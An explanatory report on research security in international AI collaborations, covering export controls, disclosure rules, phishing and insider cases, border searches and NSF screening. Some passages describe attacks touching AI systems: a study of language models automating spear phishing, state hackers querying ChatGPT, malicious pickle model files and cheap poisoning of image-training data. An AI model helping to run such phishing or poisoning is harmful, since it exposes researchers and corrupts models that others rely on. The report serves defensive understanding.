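# Security Training and Trusted Infrastructure in International AI Research Collaborations

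## What is research security, and what does AI add to it?

Research security is the set of measures that protect research and researchers from theft, interference and misuse by states or other outside parties. Governments began writing such measures into the terms of research funding in the late 2010s, largely out of concern about China. For researchers, the measures now mean filling in forms, taking courses and working on approved computers. Artificial intelligence is one of the fields most affected. *Research Security in Science and Technology*, a RAND paper (Pernin, Weinbaum et al., 2026), lists it alongside quantum computing, biotechnology and aerospace as a field where global research is especially vulnerable.

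Suppose a group at an American university wants to train a model to read chest X-rays, with partners in Canada, Germany and China. The German partner, a hospital, supplies 400,000 scans. The Canadians write much of the training code and log in to the Americans' computing cluster from Toronto. A doctoral student from the Chinese partner spends six months in the American lab. All four groups try to make the model fail before they release it, and then write a paper together.

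AI researchers ordinarily work together through co-authorship, visits, shared data, shared computing and joint model testing, and each gives a partner access to something different. A co-author sees results months before the public does. A visitor hears about failed experiments, which rarely reach a paper. Someone with a login to the cluster can use expensive processors and may be able to open other people's files if a folder is misconfigured. Someone who tests a model learns exactly where it fails.

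Official definitions of research security differ in scope. The US government's guidance, which the University of Minnesota quotes, covers misappropriation of research that harms national or economic security, related breaches of research integrity, and interference by foreign governments. The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation of 23 May 2024 on enhancing research security* (2024) uses a wider definition, which includes foreign pressure that leads students and researchers to censor themselves and the use of knowledge to suppress fundamental rights. Both definitions would apply if someone adapted the X-ray team's image-recognition code for a weapon. If a foreign police force used the code to track a minority, the European definition would clearly apply, but the American one would apply only if read loosely.

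Trusted infrastructure is the technical side of the same effort. It means computers, networks, data stores and software whose operators, users and security controls have been checked against a stated standard. Whether a system counts as trusted depends on the standard, so a cluster can satisfy a hospital's privacy rules but not a defence agency's requirements.

### The settlement of 1985

American policy still rests on a Cold War compromise. On 21 September 1985, the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive covered fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The term excluded proprietary research, industrial development and product design because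 companies and governments ordinarily restrict their results.

The worry at the time was the Soviet bloc, whose intelligence services did target universities. But a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, led by former Cornell president Dale Corson, had found that little of the technology the Soviet Union was acquiring came from universities or open scientific communication. The study also warned that the problem could grow as universities worked more closely with industry and government.

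So the White House told funding agencies to decide, before making an award, whether the work needs classification (formal secrecy). If it does, the standard procedures for secret material apply. If it does not, nobody may restrict how researchers conduct or report the federally funded work, except as US statutes provide. Agencies must also review their awards periodically to check whether the need for classification has changed.

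The rule appealed to scientists because they would know at the start which restrictions applied, but it provided no way to handle work that was neither secret nor harmless. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that academics were relieved but warned that a closer reading of the directive and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole for the administration. The exception for statutes was also significant because it left export control law in place.

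### Deemed exports and the research exemption

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of civilian technology with military uses. Under its *Export* (2016), a section of the federal export regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, called a deemed export. Releasing object code, the compiled form that a machine runs, is not a deemed export.

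The destination is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If the student visiting the X-ray team was born in China but has since become a Canadian citizen, the American lab exports to Canada when it shows the student controlled source code. If the student is still only a Chinese citizen, showing the code is an export to China and may need a licence.

Taken alone, this would make many American computer science departments very hard to run, but they can rely on the fundamental research exemption in BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Technology or software from fundamental research falls outside the export regulations if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions on it for proprietary or security reasons. A sponsor may still review a draft to protect a patent, provided the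 delay is temporary, or to make sure the paper does not reveal the sponsor's confidential information. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a US government laboratory, adds in its guidance that a team loses the exemption if it agrees to limit membership by citizenship.

The X-ray team can therefore share its code and paper freely, and the Chinese student can work on both. But the exemption covers the results of the research, not everything used to produce them. If a chip company lends the team controlled, unpublished software to speed up training, the team may still need a licence to show it to the student. If the team decides halfway through to keep its trained model private and sell it, the model loses the exemption, and any controlled technology in it comes under the regulations. Sending a partner processors is an export of goods, whatever the research is for. Under BIS rules,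 joint work with a partner on its Entity List, one of several government lists of restricted organisations, needs no licence if it stays within fundamental research, but sending that partner a controlled item may require one.

A sponsor who asks a team to leave out Chinese citizens as a precaution can make the whole project lose its exemption and fall under the licensing system. BIS makes some allowance for government-funded work, which qualifies for the exemption again once the team has satisfied the government's security controls and is free to publish. Company-funded work gets no such allowance while the restriction lasts.

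### From secret information to people's ties

The 1985 directive is still in force, and later policy respects it. But officials, who used to ask only whether information should be secret, now also ask who is doing the work, who else pays them, and what they owe in return.

The main American turning point was *National Security Presidential Memorandum-33* (NSPM-33), which President Trump signed on 14 January 2021, days before leaving office. It cites NSDD-189 and praises open research, but accuses some governments, naming China, of exploiting that openness to avoid the costs and risks of doing research themselves. It aimed to protect government-funded research, chiefly by making researchers disclose their jobs, funding, appointments and links to foreign recruitment schemes. The Justice Department was already prosecuting academics under its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022.

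Congress put much of this into statute with the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, best known for its subsidies to chip factories. The Association of American Universities' running list, *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference*, lists among the act's provisions a research security office at the National Science Foundation, a body to share information about threats, a certification that researchers belong to no "malign" foreign talent programme, and a training requirement.

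Britain took a softer approach with its Trusted Research campaign, which dates from 2019. According to the University of Cambridge's *Trusted research*, the security agencies National Protective Security Agency and National Cyber Security Centre developed the campaign to help researchers and universities protect sensitive work and intellectual property in international partnerships. The guidance leaves much of the judgement to the researcher, but the national funding body, UKRI, may refuse to fund collaborations that ignore its own research security principles.

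The Council of the European Union followed on 23 May 2024 with the recommendation that contains the EU's definition. It sought a common approach across member states that would manage risk without trying to eliminate it. The recommended policies are "country-agnostic", meaning that they cover risk from any country and do not single one out. In its *Research Security Monitor 2025* (2026), the European Commission acknowledges that the recommendation is not legally binding, and that policy is much further along in some member states than in others.

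The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, promises automated vetting of research proposals, continuous monitoring of funded projects where appropriate, and a ban on fundamental research funding for high-risk entities, including companies on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. The ban departs sharply from the 1985 policy because it restricts fundamental research without classifying any of it. The White House also credits NSPM-33 with making American research more secure, but offers no measurement to support the claim.

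### What is different about AI

Much of this policy was written with laboratories in mind, and an AI project is a poor fit for it in several ways.

The clearest addition is the model itself. Training produces a file of numbers, the model weights, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. A stolen laboratory protocol, by contrast, still requires skilled people and often months of trial and error. Weights are also easy to move. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at the common precision of two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket drive and can be sent over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection in about 19 minutes. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

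BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced AI models, according to the GAO, the US Congress's auditor. BIS later decided not to enforce the rule, although the law firm Pillsbury advises exporters that it remains codified and legally in effect. The rule would have affected few universities because its threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training. A cluster of 1,000 Nvidia H100 processors, each sustaining about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need about eight years to reach that threshold.

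AI methods are also unusually general. If the X-ray team found a way to shrink its model to run on a cheap processor in a rural clinic, the same technique would help someone fit a target-recognition model into a drone. Many sciences have this dual-use problem, but a biologist can often identify the organism or toxin that causes concern. In AI, the dangerous application may share only a method with the original project, and an agency reviewing the grant proposal would have had little reason to flag it. Test results can be misused too, because an attacker can use a careful record of how a model fails to make it fail.

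AI research also becomes public quickly. Researchers commonly post papers on public preprint servers, and code in public repositories, before any referee has read them, so a journal editor cannot raise a security question in time. The 1985 system puts its main check before the award, and in AI the next natural checkpoint is when an author uploads the work. Partners who share a code repository see the work even earlier, as someone writes each version.

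Finally, large experiments need more processors than most research groups own, so teams use national supercomputers, university clusters or commercial clouds. This weakens border controls, which work fairly well for other equipment. A government can stop a shipment of chips, but a partner abroad can log in and use chips remotely without moving them. BIS addressed a version of this problem in the 2025 rule, under which a cloud company that helps certain foreign-headquartered customers train a model with controlled weights should ask whether the customer intends to export the model, because digital weights are so easy to move abroad. Sharing machines also involves people the research team didn't choose, including the operator's staff and every other user.

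### What is already public

Much of what an AI project contains needs no protection from copying because anyone can already download it. BIS accepted this even for powerful models. As the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains, the 2025 rule left out open-weight models, whose weights are widely available. It also left out closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even above the 10^26 threshold. People have little reason to steal such a model when they can download a better one for free.

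The same test works for the rest of a project, asset by asset.

| Asset | Usual state in a university project | What a copy gives an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers and methods | Public | Nothing new |
| Released code and standard software libraries | Public | Nothing new |
| Open-weight models used as a starting point | Public | Nothing new |
| Weights the team has trained | Private until release, sometimes permanently | A working model without the cost of training it |
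| Training data | Mixed; medical and commercial data stay closed | Personal records, and the means to train a rival model |
| Unpublished results, including failures | Private for months | A head start |
| Records of a model's weaknesses | Often private until the team has fixed them | Ways to make the model fail |
| Computing accounts | Private | Scarce processor time, and perhaps a route to other users' files |
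| Know-how | In people's heads | Not something to copy; it moves when people do |

Public assets still need protection against tampering. Anyone who adds mislabelled scans to an open dataset can damage every model later trained on it, and openness may make that easier. Protecting against this requires checking where files came from and whether they have changed. Keeping foreign partners away from the files would not help.

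If the X-ray team starts from an open model and plans to publish, it has only a few things to keep confidential: the hospital's scans, the logins, the record of weaknesses, and a few months of unpublished work. The new weights should also stay confidential until the planned release, and perhaps beyond it, because models can memorise parts of their training data and these were trained on patients' scans. The team would do well to settle this before anyone posts the weights, because nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded.

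## What security risks do researchers face?

Someone who wanted the X-ray team's scans, passwords or unpublished results could trick a team member by email, recruit one, search a laptop at a border, or plant malicious code in software that the team installs. The attacker might be a foreign intelligence service, an employee who plans to found a start-up, or a criminal who only wants free use of the team's processors. Some researchers also face threats from their own government, which can stop them from travelling or pressure their relatives.

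The evidence for these risks is uneven. Court records are the most reliable guide to what one person did, because the defence has had a chance to contest them, although an indictment alone is only an accusation. Security companies publish incident reports with technical detail that other specialists can check, but they rarely name the victims, and because they sell protection, they have an incentive to overstate threats. Intelligence agencies often issue warnings without details that outsiders can verify. Surveys come closest to measuring how common a problem is, though many measure how worried people are about it rather than how often it happens.

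### Phishing and stolen passwords

Phishing means sending a message that tricks someone into opening a file or giving up a password. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to one person. AI researchers are convenient targets because their papers and web pages list their colleagues, projects and email addresses.

The security company Proofpoint spotted one such campaign in May 2024. Proofpoint's *Security Brief* reports that the targets included people in universities, private companies and government. Fewer than ten people received the email that month, all of them tied to one leading American AI organisation, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024).

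OpenAI disclosed in *SweetSpecter* (2024) that the same group had emailed its own staff. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user with a problem and attached a compressed folder. Anyone who opened the file inside would have seen a document full of ChatGPT error messages. In the background, the computer would have installed a program that let the attackers run commands, take screenshots and copy files. OpenAI's filters stopped the emails to company addresses. The attackers had also written to some employees' personal addresses, and OpenAI does not say what happened to those emails.

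Attackers can obtain files without malware by posing as a colleague and asking for them. *When 'Hello from a Colleague' Is an Act of Espionage*, an article from the University of Texas at Austin's security operations centre, reports that Song Wu impersonated American engineers and researchers by email for four years. His email addresses sometimes differed from the real ones by only a character or two, and the campaign reached several federal agencies and universities. American prosecutors indicted Song in 2024, but the charges have not been tested at trial. The method would suit a project like the X-ray team's, where people in several countries send each other code every day and some have never met.

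The most serious recent case is a long espionage campaign against North American research centres, which Google's threat intelligence group described in June 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The attackers, whom Google calls UNC6508 and links to China, sought medical, AI and military information. They got in through a server running REDCap, a web application that medical researchers use to collect and store study data.

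At one American medical university, intruders installed malware that recorded every username and password typed at the login page and hid them in the university's database. They then gained access to a domain administrator account, which controls users and machines across a network, according to UT Austin RSOC's *A hidden hand in the research lab*. They also changed the email system's compliance rules, which organisations normally use to catch messages that break policy. The altered rules forwarded sensitive messages to a Gmail account the attackers controlled, according to Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware.

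UT Austin RSOC says this lasted more than 14 months, while Paganini (2026), in *China-linked actor spent two years inside medical research networks*, says it lasted more than two years. Both date it from September 2023 to November 2025, a span of 26 months. Google has "high confidence" in its attribution, which it bases on overlaps in the attackers' infrastructure and on their choice of targets. This is respectable technical evidence, but nobody has tested it in court.

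This case is close to the X-ray team's own situation because hospitals use systems like REDCap to hold the patient information that goes with scans. A team member could follow every rule about suspicious emails and still have a password stolen through a compromised login page.

UNC6508 was not the only group in university networks. In July 2026 Proofpoint reported that hackers with ties to China had broken into American and Canadian universities (Leogrande, *One Email to Own the Server*, 2026). They concentrated on physics and engineering departments, and on professors and administrators with national security ties. Proofpoint had identified fewer than ten victims and thought the total might reach a few dozen. That would be a sizable share of the couple of hundred universities that do most of the research in the two countries, out of several thousand colleges in total.

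### How AI helps the attackers

Spear phishing used to take time, because somebody had to read about the target and write a plausible message. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, tested whether language models could do that work. They divided 101 participants into four groups and counted how many clicked the link in the email they received.

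| Who prepared the email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Control group | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI, fully automated | 54% |
| AI with a human in the loop | 56% |

The automated tool also built an accurate profile of the target in 88% of cases. With roughly 25 people in each group, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so the exact tie between AI and the experts is weak evidence that they are equally effective. The gap between the AI and the control group is too large to attribute to chance. A click does not by itself give an attacker access, but an attacker who once had time to study ten professors can now study every author at a conference.

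OpenAI found that the group behind the emails to its staff had been using ChatGPT in 2024 to look for software vulnerabilities, ask which themes would interest government employees, and write variations of a fake job offer. OpenAI judged that the group had gained nothing from the models that it couldn't have found elsewhere.

That judgement is more than two years old, and models have improved a lot since. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to the news site CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. According to Nippon.com, Japan's privacy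 regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, and many of these probably involved AI.

These figures cover organisations of every kind, with no separate count of the universities or laboratories that attackers hit. Universities still have reason to worry, because departments and research groups often run their own servers, sometimes long after the student who set them up has left. An unpatched server is more dangerous when attackers can easily search for all of them.

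### Insiders

Insiders already have legitimate access, so filters and passwords do little to stop them. The best-documented AI case is Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019.

Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information from Google's network to a personal Google cloud account, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). During that period, Ding was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded another company, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer.

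The files described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large models, and some were chip blueprints, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft was of engineering knowledge, not model weights, and a buyer would still have needed chips, money and skilled staff to use it.

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the thefts as benefiting the People's Republic of China. But economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government, and on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out those seven convictions for lack of evidence. According to MLex's *Former Google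 engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government affiliations or that Ding meant to give the secrets to an official. The judge thought the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

The seven theft convictions stood. Each carried a maximum of ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Miller reports an additional fine of $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. Ding was appealing in October, when the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four Chinese investment entities (MLex, *Former Google engineer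 Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

A court has established the theft, but not that China's government was behind it. Many people were therefore mistaken to classify the case as state espionage after the January verdict. A researcher's employer loses the same files either way, but screening for government ties would be less likely to catch someone who steals them to launch a start-up.

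A university might also find such a case harder to bring. American trade-secret law protects information only if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and the secrecy gives it economic value. The X-ray team's training code, stored in a folder that four institutions can open, might not qualify unless the partners have agreed to keep it confidential.

Some insiders work for a state. *European research security* (James, Flanagan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Russian scientist at a German university whom police arrested for passing information about Europe's Ariane rocket programme to Russia. The scientist allegedly received €2,500 in cash for it, and a Munich court later imposed a one-year suspended sentence. A university looking for unexplained wealth would not have noticed such a small sum.

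### Hidden affiliations and foreign talent programmes

A foreign talent programme is a state-backed scheme that recruits researchers abroad. Many countries try to attract scientists, and joining such a programme is not theft. Problems arise when a researcher hides a second salary or laboratory. The funder then doesn't know who else has a claim on the results, and the university may be paying for time the researcher has promised to someone else.

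The Harvard chemist Charles Lieber is the best-known example. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of lying to federal investigators about ties to China's Thousand Talents Plan and of tax offences connected with payments from Wuhan University of Technology. Prosecutors did not charge him with stealing anything. The case is strong evidence that he concealed a lucrative arrangement, but it provides no evidence that he passed on secrets. In 2025 Lieber took a post at a Tsinghua University campus in Shenzhen.

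Ding is also a partial example. In late 2023, Ding applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government and wrote about helping China gain internationally competitive computing power, according to VOA Chinese. Prosecutors used such material to argue that Ding intended to help the state, but the judge did not find it sufficient.

Other approaches are less formal. According to the Czech security service, as reported by James and colleagues, some recruiters contact academics on LinkedIn, offer them money for written reports and use the work to build a closer relationship. In France, a foreign company hired a scientist to manage its French subsidiary, then used the scientist's reputation and contacts to recruit others from the same research centre.

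Institutions can also hide their ties. A Chinese intelligence agent in Germany worked through the owners of a German company to sign a cooperation agreement with a university, which then passed its research to the company. In another French case, a foreign military university began an official partnership in fundamental research. When the French side limited its access, the university used its existing contacts to start informal applied research, which the French scientists did not declare. A partnership that is harmless when a university approves it can therefore become a security risk later.

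Money can also buy influence over what academics discuss. In 2019, Charles University in Prague faced a crisis over the Chinese Embassy's covert funding of conferences at the university's Czech-China Centre.

Many of these accounts come from security services that left out the names, dates and technology involved. The accounts may well be accurate, but outsiders can't check them, and a single published example doesn't show how many similar cases the agency has.

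### Travel, and pressure from a researcher's own government

Researchers who cross a border with a laptop may be carrying years of unpublished work, and they have little power to refuse a search. According to James and colleagues, France's domestic intelligence service advises researchers to travel with "burner" equipment used only for stays abroad, and to take as little information as possible. Czech intelligence has warned that some prominent academics receive official invitations and that intelligence officers then approach them during the visit.

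In the best-known recent search of a researcher's devices, American border officers refused entry to a French space scientist who was travelling to a conference near Houston in March 2025. France's research minister said the officers had found messages critical of President Trump's science policy. The Department of Homeland Security said the scientist was carrying confidential information from Los Alamos National Laboratory in breach of an agreement. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

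Border searches are one of the few risks with an official count. US Customs and Border Protection searched about 47,000 devices in the 2024 fiscal year, roughly one for every 9,000 arriving travellers. The count does not separate researchers from tourists, and officers don't choose people at random, so a scientist with a sensitive speciality may be much more likely to be searched.

Researchers from China may have trouble leaving the country. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travelers might reveal confidential information, or that US authorities might detain an executive and use the case in negotiations. *The Information* reported soon afterwards that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek could not travel freely because their passports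 were being held. Both reports are credible, but they relied on unnamed sources and don't establish how many people the limits cover or whether academics at ordinary universities face them.

Such a limit could harm the X-ray team more than a spy could. If the Chinese partner's best engineer can't attend meetings, the others lose that engineer's help and may never learn the real reason.

Governments can also put pressure on researchers through their families. A research security officer at a Dutch university told James and colleagues about a concern that states might coerce foreign students by threatening their relatives, their funding or the students themselves, though this was not a documented case. Better evidence comes from Amnesty International, which interviewed 32 students from mainland China and Hong Kong in Europe and North America for a 2024 report. Almost a third said that officials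 had harassed their families to stop the students criticising the government. Amnesty was studying political activism, so its interviews show that officials put pressure on students through their relatives, but not that they do so to obtain research. The group was also too small to apply the proportion to Chinese students in general.

A student in that position is primarily a victim. Treating the student only as a possible leak would discourage them from telling somebody, which is the one thing that might help.

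### Tampered software, data and models

AI researchers install a lot of code that they haven't read. A typical project depends on dozens of free software packages, each of which may depend on others. An attacker who controls any one of these packages can run code on the researcher's machine.

In the last week of December 2022, someone attacked users of PyTorch, one of the most widely used AI software libraries. PyTorch's experimental daily version relied on a component called torchtriton, which its developers hosted on their own server. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the main public index of Python software. The standard installer gave priority to the public copy, so people who installed the daily version on Linux over about five days got the attacker's code. It collected usernames, login keys and files from the user's home folder and sent them out. The stable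 version, which most people use, was unaffected. PyTorch's developers published these details, which makes them good technical evidence.

Model files can also carry malicious code, because pickle, a common format for model weights, lets a file run commands as soon as someone loads it. In early 2024 the security company JFrog found about 100 models with malicious code on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Some of the uploaders may have been security researchers testing the site, so the number of real attacks was probably lower. If a student on the X-ray team loaded such a file on the cluster, the attacker's commands would run with the student's permissions.

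Poisoned training data is harder to spot because no code has to run. Large image collections often consist of web links, which go dead when their owners stop paying for the domain. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated in 2023 that for $60 they could have bought enough expired domains to replace 0.01% of the images in one popular collection. They didn't carry out the attack, so their calculation shows that it was cheap and practical but should not be counted as an incident.

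### Break-ins at supercomputers and stolen processor time

Academic supercomputers attract attackers because they have powerful processors and many remote users. In May 2020, operators shut down several across Europe within days of each other. ARCHER, then Britain's national research supercomputer, closed to users on 11 May after an attack on its login machines. Centres in Germany and Switzerland also went offline.

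The security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, published technical details of two sets of attacks in which intruders used stolen login keys to move from one centre to another. In one set, they used the machines to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. Their purpose in the other was unclear. Researchers often hold accounts at several centres, and many leave their keys on one machine so that they can reach another, so a weak system in one country can give intruders access to a well-run system in another.

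The attack disrupted users' work whether or not any files were stolen. ARCHER's operators made every user replace their passwords and keys, and research stopped while they rebuilt the system. If the X-ray team's cluster closed for two weeks before a conference deadline, the Toronto group would lose that time even if the intruder had no interest in their research.

People with valid accounts can also misuse shared machines. In 2014 the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported that a researcher had used supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoin. The mining used over $150,000 of computer time and produced bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000. Unauthorized AI training could be harder to notice. Mining programs are fairly distinctive, but an outside company training a model through a researcher's login would be running the same sort of software as everyone else on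 the cluster.

### What universities know about the threat

*Securing the UK's AI Research Ecosystem* (2025) examines how well academics understand these risks in AI. The study comes from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, and has co-authors at Cardiff University. It is the first of its kind to focus on AI, according to DIGIT's *UK’s AI Research Ecosystem Needs Heightened Security, Report Finds*.

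Cardiff University's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025) reports that CETaS researchers found that awareness varies across universities and that academics have little incentive to follow the government's guidance. Academics struggle to predict how someone might misuse their work, and they must spend time checking foreign partners without a clear view of current threats.

Incentives mostly discourage researchers from taking security precautions. Journals often reject papers whose authors withhold data or code, and the security guidance isn't binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers*. Academics who want advice also have to work out which of many government departments to ask. Careful researchers therefore lose time, and perhaps publications, and gain little in return. Shortages of money also tempt academics to accept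 dubious funding or better-paid jobs with organisations that may have links to hostile states.

Several of CETaS's 13 recommendations concern information: regular official guidance on high-risk foreign institutions, more money for the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team, and a shared repository of checks on partners, so that universities don't repeat each other's work. The trade journalist Mark Say reports in *Alan Turing Institute warns of security risk to AI research* that CETaS also wants the security agencies to brief publishers and journals, and journals to adopt a standard risk assessment before publication. CETaS also wants funders to pay for security work and to make grants conditional on universities training new staff and research students.

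Other proposals would standardise the terms of government grants, keep more AI talent in British universities, and reduce journals' bias towards research with public data and code. Others would create a classified map of AI research in British universities and have research-intensive universities set up committees to help academics assess risk, according to TechRadar's *Nation-state threats are targeting UK AI research*.

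CETaS also asked the National Protective Security Authority to declassify and publish cases that it had intercepted or disrupted. This may be the most useful proposal, because security agencies ask academics to guard against threats whose details they keep secret. In April 2024, for example, the security service MI5 briefed university leaders on hostile states' efforts to steal intellectual property, according to ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations*, but the briefing did not include doctoral students deciding whether to share a dataset.

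The British government commissioned the Manchester study by James and colleagues, which covers all fields, not just AI. Between September 2024 and March 2025, the researchers studied policy documents, press reports and publication data from the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. They also conducted 89 interviews, including 16 preliminary ones in the UK.

Officials and university managers interviewed in all seven countries described similar threats, but with different emphases. They usually named China, Russia and Iran, although their official policies do not single out any country. Czech interviewees worried most about foreign interference, while those in the Netherlands and Spain put more emphasis on cybersecurity.

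James and colleagues also attribute many risks to carelessness: universities that don't check partners, contracts that leave ownership of results unclear, and staff who don't realise that an email can count as an export. Several French interviewees knew of partners who had filed patents on joint work without consent. Sweden's national auditors found that universities often don't know which of their data needs protection. These problems can arise without espionage, and a university can fix most of them without asking about anyone's nationality.

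The study gives a good account of what research managers in Europe believe, but little reliable evidence of how often security incidents occur. Many interviewees were reluctant to discuss incidents at their own institutions, so the researchers added examples from government reports and the press. They could not develop satisfactory measures of how threat perceptions differ between countries. They also could not assess what individual researchers know, because they chose to interview leaders, managers and officials.

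The available figures don't show how often cyberattacks involve AI research. James and colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 academic leaders and funders in which 82% called cybersecurity a top priority but only 45% felt well prepared. In October 2024, Microsoft warned that almost half of British higher education institutions were experiencing breaches or cyberattacks every week, ITPro reported. That figure measures frequency, but it combines attacks with successful breaches, covers whole universities, and does not separate criminals from states. The fraction that involved AI research could be large or close to zero.

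Published incidents can't settle the matter either, because they include only attacks that someone noticed and disclosed. UNC6508 went undetected for about two years in a network that many people used every day. A university may have no recorded break-ins because its security is good or because nobody is looking for them.

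## Who may take part, and who decides?

Theft is hard to spot afterwards, so governments try to judge people and partnerships before the work starts. In the United States, the agency funding the research makes most of these judgements, and one agency may fund a project that another would have to refuse. Suppose the X-ray team applies for federal money and its Chinese partner works at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, one of China's leading universities.

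### What the researchers declare

Each senior researcher fills in two standard forms. One lists every post the researcher holds, including unpaid and foreign ones, and the other lists all their research support from elsewhere, including equipment and staff that someone else pays for. According to AAU, six large funders had adopted the forms by February 2026, among them the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Defense Department and the National Institutes of Health.

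The researchers also make the two certifications that the CHIPS and Science Act requires, on security training and "malign" foreign talent programmes. A programme counts as malign only if a country of concern or a listed institution backs it and it attaches improper conditions to its benefits, such as requiring a researcher to hide the arrangement, hand over intellectual property without permission or recruit colleagues. Writing a paper with a Chinese scientist or speaking at a Chinese conference does not normally count.

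Universities with NSF funding have to make declarations too. Each year they must report any support of $50,000 or more from a source associated with a country of concern. If Shanghai Jiao Tong paid the American university $60,000 towards the visiting student's costs, the American university would have to include the payment in its report.

The student would probably not fill in the researchers' forms, which are for senior staff, but would need a visa. Under a 2020 presidential proclamation, consulates refuse visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which directs civilian technology to the armed forces. A consular officer who has never read the grant proposal may therefore decide whether the student takes part.

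These checks depend heavily on researchers' honesty. A researcher who conceals a second salary, as Charles Lieber did, will pass them until someone compares the disclosure forms with published papers, foreign university websites or bank records.

### What each list forbids

The university's research office next checks the partners' names against the government's restricted-party lists. These lists have very different legal effects, though researchers often refer to them all as "the blacklist".

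| List | Who keeps it | Legal effect | If the X-ray team's partner were on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list | Treasury | Freezes the party's property under US control and bans almost all dealings with it | The Americans would have to stop, unless an exemption or a Treasury licence covered the work |
| Entity List | Commerce | Requires a licence to send the party goods, software or technology covered by the export rules | They could still do fundamental research together, but might need a licence to ship a processor |
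| Section 1286 list | Defense | Bars Defense Department money for fundamental research with listed institutions | They would need another funder, or another partner |
| Section 1260H list | Defense | Names Chinese military companies, which cannot receive the department's fundamental research awards | Mostly relevant to equipment and company partners |

The SDN list is the harshest, and it covers any organisation at least half owned by listed parties. The law exempts finished information, such as a published paper. Helping a listed institute write a new paper is riskier, because Treasury may regard the help as a service. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has had a dispute over what sanctions mean for its authors.

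When the name of a researcher on the project matches a name on the list, someone in the research office has to check whether they are the same person. Many Chinese researchers share a name once it is written in the Latin alphabet, so a careless office may turn away the wrong scientist.

### The application to NSF

NSF screens some proposals through a process called Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST). Zhang (2024) reported in *Getting to ‘Yes’* that NSF applies it to proposals that are close to winning funding and meet certain risk criteria. Scientific reviewers therefore judge the X-ray proposal first, and most rejected applicants never undergo security screening.

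The process has three branches. First, NSF checks the posts that researchers currently hold, which would include an unpaid visiting post in Shanghai if the American professor had one. Second, it looks for failures to comply with disclosure and other requirements. Third, it considers whether it can foresee a use of the research that would matter to national security. For example, an official might ask whether a method for shrinking image-recognition models would also suit a drone.

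After a worrying answer, NSF can still agree a mitigation plan, which is a set of changes that lower the risk enough for the work to go ahead. The professor might resign the visiting post, or the team might keep the code for small processors out of the shared folder until publication. Zhang wrote that NSF aims to be able to keep funding risky projects and would settle each plan case by case. This gives the team a fair chance, but makes the outcome hard to predict while they are writing the proposal.

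NSF began piloting its TRUST framework with quantum research in the 2025 fiscal year. According to Nextgov's *NSF releases new framework for ensuring security in scientific research* (2024), NSF planned to apply lessons from the pilot, then extend TRUST to other fields, including AI, and then scale up the reviews.

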